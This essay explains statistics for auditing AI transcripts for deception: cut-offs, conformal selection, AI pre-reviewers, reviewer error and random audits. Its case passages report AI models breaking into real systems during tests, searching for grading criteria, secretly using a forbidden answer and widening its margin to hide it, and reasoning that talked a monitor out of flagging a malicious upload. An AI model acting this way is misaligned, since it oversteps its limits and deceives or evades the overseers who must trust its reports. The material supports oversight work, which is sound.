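| Value of a catch, in reviews | Highest local FDR worth reading | Score cut-off | Leads | Hours | Deceptive transcripts found | False share |
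|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4.30 | 47 | 8 | 38 | 18% |
| 10 | 90% | 3.75 | 147 | 25 | 60 | 59% |
| 100 | 99% | 3.15 | 886 | 148 | 80 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 2.58 | 5,091 | 849 | 92 | 98% |

BH at 0.1 stops at a score of 4.5, where the local FDR is 31%. Stopping there makes sense only if catching a deceptive output is worth about 1.45 reviews, or less than 15 minutes of a reviewer's time. Few auditors would put such a low value on learning that a model had lied to a customer about a refund. Efron's limit of 20% on the local FDR implies an even lower value, 1.25 reviews.

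Suppose reviewers cost $60 an hour, so each lead costs $10 to review, and each catch is worth $1,000. The list from BH at 0.1 costs about $340 to review and is worth about $31,000. The list from a cut-off of 3.15 costs about $8,900 and is worth about $80,000. After review costs, the auditor gains about $40,000 more from the second list, even though more than nine in ten of its leads are false.

The rule treats every confirmed case as equally valuable. That is right if the auditor wants to compensate everyone the model misled, but it is often wrong. If the aim is to learn whether the model invents refunds at all, a handful of confirmed cases may be enough. The auditor can then start with the highest-scoring leads, nearly all of which are real, and stop early.

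The rule also leaves out the harm from a mistaken finding, such as a false public accusation. If people investigate every case before publishing it, that harm is a poor reason to leave leads unread, unless the reviewers make many mistakes.

### A fixed number of hours

Often the review time is fixed first, and it determines the cut-off. An auditor with 50 hours can read 300 leads at 10 minutes each and should read the 300 with the highest scores, or the lowest local FDRs if those give a different order. In the million-transcript screen, the cut-off is then about 3.5, and the auditor finds 69 deceptive transcripts.

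The auditor can estimate the false share of such a list before anyone reads it, using the same reasoning as BH. The 300th smallest p-value will be about 0.00023, so about 230 innocent transcripts should have p-values at least that small, which is 77% of the list. If the p-values are valid and independent, and the budget fixed the list's length in advance, this estimate is very nearly right on average.

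It stops being reliable when the auditor looks at the scores first and then picks the length that gives the most attractive estimate. By chance, some lengths will look better than they are, and the auditor will tend to choose one of those. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, propose a method called post-hoc conformal selection that allows this choice. They designed it for picking promising candidates, such as molecules to test as drugs, but an auditor with a reference set of innocent transcripts could adapt it:

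1. Give every transcript a score that is never negative.
2. Divide each transcript's score by the average of all the reference scores and its own. The result is an e-value, because it averages 1 for an innocent transcript.
3. Sort the *m* e-values from largest to smallest.
4. For the top *k* transcripts, estimate the false share as *m* / (*k* × the *k*th largest e-value).
5. Choose any *k*, using the estimates, the budget or both.

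The proof resembles the one for e-BH. Suppose *V* of the top *k* transcripts are innocent. The ratio of the actual false share, *V*/*k*, to the estimate is *V* times the *k*th largest e-value, divided by *m*. Each of those *V* transcripts has an e-value at least that large, so the ratio is at most the sum of all the innocent transcripts' e-values, divided by *m*. That sum doesn't depend on *k* and averages at most *m*, so the ratio averages at most 1, however the auditor chose *k*.

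This guarantee allows the average estimate to be well below the FDR. Suppose the estimated false share is 10% in half of all screens, where no leads are false, and 50% in the other half, where every lead is false. The ratio of the actual false share to the estimate is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, so it averages 1 and the guarantee holds. But the actual false share averages 50%, while the estimate averages only 30%. Zhu and Simeone show that the average estimate is approximately an upper bound on the FDR when the estimate doesn't vary much.

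The experiments compared the method with three alternatives. In one experiment on 58,000 sensor readings, the list had to include at least a tenth of the test items. The method met this requirement in every run, with an average ratio close to 1. Reporting the BH level of whichever list looked best gave an average ratio above 1, so it understated the errors. Using half of the reference data to choose the level and the other half to make the selection was safe, but the list was often too short.

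When deception is rare, choosing the length of the list after seeing the scores can make the estimated share of false discoveries far too high. For the million transcripts, a natural score is how many times as likely a transcript's detector score would be if the transcript were deceptive than if it were honest. Even with an enormous reference set, the estimate for the top 16 transcripts would be about 38%, although only about 2% of them are false discoveries. For the top 34, it would be 133%, which is uninformative because the true share can't exceed 100%. An auditor with a fixed budget would do better to set the length of the list before looking at the scores.

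Once reviewers have read the whole list, their verdicts replace these estimates. If they confirm 69 of 300 leads, the false share is 77%, assuming they made no mistakes. The estimates are mainly useful beforehand, for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

### An AI reviewer before the human one

Many developers shorten the list by having a language model read the leads first. When Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude, prompted Claude models flag about 1% of the traffic they check. Another automated filter drops 95% of the main monitor's flags, and a summarising tool then selects the most worrying transcripts for researchers.

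Each stage misses some real cases, and the fractions caught multiply. If a detector catches 95% of deceptive transcripts, an AI reviewer passes on 80% of those, and a person recognises 90% of the deceptive transcripts they receive, the whole process finds 68%. To test its filter, Anthropic inserted five transcripts of staged misbehaviour into a day's traffic, and four of them reached the end of the process. With five transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the filter's recall runs from 28% to 99%. The filter also failed to pass on two real incidents in which Claude had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, although the monitor had flagged both.

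An AI reviewer is worth adding only if it does better than a stricter cut-off. Suppose the auditor of the million transcripts uses the cut-off of 2.33, then adds an AI reviewer that removes 95% of the false leads and keeps 80% of the true ones. This leaves about 500 false leads and 76 true ones. Raising the cut-off to 3.3 without the reviewer leaves about 483 false leads and 76 true ones. A reviewer of that quality helps much more when the detector gives only a yes or no, because there is no cut-off to raise.

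The largest published example is a 2026 search by Anthropic for cases where Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The target was unauthorised access rather than deception, but the problem of scale is the same. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including evaluations, training runs and logs of agents working for other agents. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

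At 10 minutes each, human review of all 9.2 million transcripts would have taken about 1.5 million hours. That is a year's work for about 770 people and would cost $92 million at $60 an hour. The four incidents involved seven runs, so reviewers would have read about 1.3 million transcripts for each of those runs.

Even with an AI reviewer, the false-positive rate has to be extremely low. If Claude had wrongly passed one in 1,000 of the flagged transcripts on to people, they would still have had 9,200 to read, or about 1,500 hours of work, to find seven real cases. The initial scan was possible because a model that reaches the internet usually leaves an address in the transcript, which a simple program can find. A search for deception would lack this advantage, since a false claim that a refund went through, for example, contains no such marker.

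A short list of flagged transcripts can also make the reader overconfident. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with Claude while Claude's filters against biological misuse were off. Anthropic later had a Claude model screen the transcripts it had kept. Apart from deliberate tests, the model flagged 62, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. People could read 62 transcripts in about 10 hours, but they couldn't tell from those transcripts whether the model had missed any misuse in the rest.

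### Transcripts that nobody screened

The search of 481 million transcripts followed a smaller one that had missed an incident. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Within a day of starting, the company found three incidents involving six runs.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to gather transcripts quickly, leaving it to decide where to search. The agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and discovered a fourth incident from January.

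No cut-off would have prevented this, because the missing transcripts never received a score. BH would still have controlled the false discovery rate among the 141,006 runs. An auditor should therefore compare the number of transcripts screened with an independent count, such as one from billing records or server logs, before calculating any error rate.

Deliberate sampling has a similar effect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's monitors checks 25% of consequential actions in its most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. At 0.2%, an isolated deceptive exchange has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. About 1,500 such exchanges would have to occur for a 95% chance that at least one reached the monitor.

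### Flagging transcripts by feature activity

Detectors that read a model's internal state also produce leads, and a reviewer must then work out why a feature was active. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an automated process to identify sparse autoencoder features related to concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. It periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded each feature's highest activity in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of the feature's activity on a calibration set.

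This is equivalent to selecting every transcript with a conformal p-value of about 0.01 or less, so each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If 20 features vary independently, about 18% of ordinary transcripts will have at least one flag. Long transcripts will have more flags than short ones unless the auditor calibrates for length.

Nobody could read that many leads individually, so Anthropic used Claude to sort them into clusters. It removed the clusters where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a story about it. It then filtered the rest for notable behaviour, and people reviewed the most concerning clusters.

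Reviewers can save time by grouping similar transcripts into clusters and reading a few from each. If 10,000 flagged transcripts formed 200 clusters and reviewers read three from each, at ten minutes per transcript, they would need 100 hours instead of 1,667. But they can miss a deceptive transcript if it falls in a cluster that looks harmless. For example, a transcript in which a model lies to a user while helping to write a story about a liar might well be grouped with harmless stories and go unread.

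In one transcript found this way, a feature that Anthropic labels "strategic manipulation" became active while Claude searched the computer's files for the criteria it would be graded on. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without the tool to do so. A feature related to guilt became active as it considered emptying the files instead, which it then did. Anthropic presents these as case studies. They show that the method can find transcripts worth reading, but they don't show what share of its leads are real.

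A reviewer may have to establish both what a model did and whether it did so deliberately, as a separate case from Anthropic's internal use shows. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer. It submitted that answer without mentioning this, and widened the margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. A reviewer who saw only the final answer would have found nothing wrong. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident, but features related to cheating became active afterwards.

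### Reviewer error

All of these calculations assume that reviewers are always right. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports cases where they were wrong. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged training environments (the tasks on which a model practises) that rewarded cheating or were broken, and people then judged each flag. Problems began to appear faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

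Even careful readers can disagree about what a model believed. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that its three incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude appeared to think the systems it attacked were simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic decided that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards believing this despite plenty of evidence against it. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

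A model's reasoning can mislead automated reviewers too. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public website. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But another model had noticed and described the harm it was doing, and the monitor flagged that transcript only when it could see the reasoning. It therefore seems sensible to have one reviewer read the full transcript and another read only the actions and their results.

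A small rate of wrong confirmations does the most damage on a long list. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of deceptive leads but also confirm 5% of innocent ones by mistake:

| Score cut-off | Correctly confirmed | Wrongly confirmed | Share of findings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 28 | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 45 | 1.6 | 3% |
| 3.5 | 62 | 12 | 16% |
| 3 | 76 | 67 | 47% |
| 2.33 | 86 | 500 | 85% |

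Reviewers have a false-positive rate, just as detectors do. With the loosest cut-off, most of the transcripts they "confirm" as deceptive are innocent, for the same reason that most of the leads were. At a cut-off of 3, having a second person independently check every finding adds 24 hours of work and leaves about 68 correct findings and three or four wrong ones. The improvement will be smaller if both reviewers tend to misjudge the same transcripts.

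Reviewer error also changes which leads are worth reading. Suppose catching a deceptive output is worth the effort of 100 reviews, and a wrong finding does as much harm as a catch does good. Reviewer error at the rates above then raises the best cut-off from 3.15 to 3.63.

The auditor can correct the estimated false share if the error rates are known. Let *s* be the share of deceptive leads that reviewers confirm, *f* the share of innocent leads that they confirm, and *C* the share of all leads that they confirm. Then

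false share = (*s* − *C*) / (*s* − *f*)

At a cut-off of 3, reviewers with these error rates confirm 10% of all leads. The formula then gives (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.05), or 94%, which is correct. To measure *s* and *f*, the auditor can mix transcripts known to be deceptive or innocent into the reviewers' lists without telling them which ones they are.

Having two people review the same leads is easier, but simple agreement can be misleading. If each of them called a random 10% of leads deceptive, they would agree on 82% of leads by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

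kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who agree on 90% of leads would then have a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even high agreement doesn't prove that they are right, since both may have accepted the model's account of what it did.

Ten minutes is therefore a reasonable time for deciding whether to investigate a lead further, but not for reaching a finding. If each of the 69 true leads at a cut-off of 3.5 needs a full eight-hour investigation, the investigations take about 550 hours in total, eleven times as long as reading the whole list. False leads then take up a small part of the total review time, as long as reviewers can dismiss them quickly.

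### Why selected leads look stronger than they are

A transcript gets onto the list partly because it is suspicious and partly because chance raised its score. Deceptive transcripts score 4 on average, but those that pass a cut-off of 4.5 average 5.1. Innocent transcripts score 0 on average, but those that pass average 4.7. This inflation is often called the winner's curse. If an auditor scored the same transcripts again with new, independent errors, the two groups' averages would fall back towards 4 and 0.

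An auditor shouldn't report the score that selected a lead as a measure of how serious the lead is. Likewise, an automated auditor shouldn't estimate how often a pattern occurs from the same runs it used to find the pattern, so it has to test the pattern on new runs.

Confirmed leads are also a bad test set for the detector that found them. All of them scored above the cut-off, so the detector's recall on them would be 100% no matter how many deceptive outputs it had missed. To measure recall, auditors need examples from another source, such as user complaints.

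Scoring leads a second time on fresh data can save reviewers a lot of reading. Suppose the auditor takes the 302 leads with scores above 3.5, obtains an independent second score for each, and keeps those whose second score is at least 2. About 68 of the 69 deceptive leads would remain, along with five of the 233 innocent ones. Reviewers would need 12 hours instead of 50.

Rescoring depends on the new score having errors unrelated to the old ones. Running the same probe on the same transcript again would give the same score. A different kind of detector is better, though both detectors may mistake sarcasm for lying. The auditor could also rerun the prompt, but a model that lied once may not lie the next time, and an honest rerun would not clear the original transcript. If the prompt's wording set off the detector, an innocent rerun will also score highly.

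### Auditing the unflagged transcripts

To learn how much deception a screen misses, people have to read some of the transcripts it didn't select. If they read *n* of these, chosen at random, and find no deception, they can be 95% confident that the rate of deception among the unselected transcripts is below about 3/*n*, because a rate of 3/*n* would give only about a 5% chance of finding none.

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged transcripts from the million and find no deception. That takes 500 hours, ten times as long as reviewing the leads at a cut-off of 3.5. The upper limit on the rate of deception is then 1 in 1,000, so the unflagged transcripts could still include about 1,000 deceptive ones. If the reviewers recognise only 90% of deceptive transcripts, that number rises to about 1,100.

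The screen with a cut-off of 3.5 misses 31 deceptive transcripts. Reviewers would have to read about 32,000 random transcripts to expect to find one of them. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 31 remained, they would have to read nearly 100,000 and find no deceptive ones, which would take about 16,000 hours.

A random audit can reveal a large blind spot in the detector. If the model were deliberately underperforming in 1 in 500 transcripts and the detector couldn't recognise this at all, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would contain about six cases. The chance of missing all of them would be 0.25%, provided reviewers could recognise underperformance when they saw it.

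Smaller audits find only common problems. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the automated scoring of Claude Mythos Preview. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores, and they found few important problems that the scoring had missed. If 60 of the transcripts had been random and none had contained a missed problem, the upper limit on the rate of missed problems would have been about 5%.

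Auditors can find more of the missed cases by reading just below the cut-off. About 1,130 of the million transcripts score between 3 and 3.5, and 15 of them are deceptive. A random 200 of these would take 33 hours to read and contain two or three deceptive transcripts on average. If reviewers found three, the auditor would multiply by 1,130/200 to estimate about 17 in the whole band. A sample from this band can't reveal a kind of deception that scores near zero, so it is best to divide the audit between the band and the rest of the traffic.

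Another approach is to estimate the total number of deceptions by comparing two independent searches. Suppose the detector leads to 69 confirmed deceptions, while user complaints lead to 20, 14 of which are among the 69. The detector has found 14 out of 20, or 70%, of the cases known from complaints. If it does equally well on all deception, the total is about 69/0.7, or 99. This takes much less reading than a random audit, but the estimate will be too low because blatant lies are easier for both the detector and the users to notice. Deception that neither can recognise will not affect the estimate.

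Planted transcripts have the same limitation, because they contain only the kinds of deception somebody thought of. An auditor would need about 60 of them to measure recall of around 80% to within 10 percentage points. The choice of examples can matter far more than the number. Anthropic's monitor flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour in one test set. A METR researcher then spent three weeks looking for ways to evade the monitoring, and the monitor caught almost none of the transcripts that used the most effective ones.
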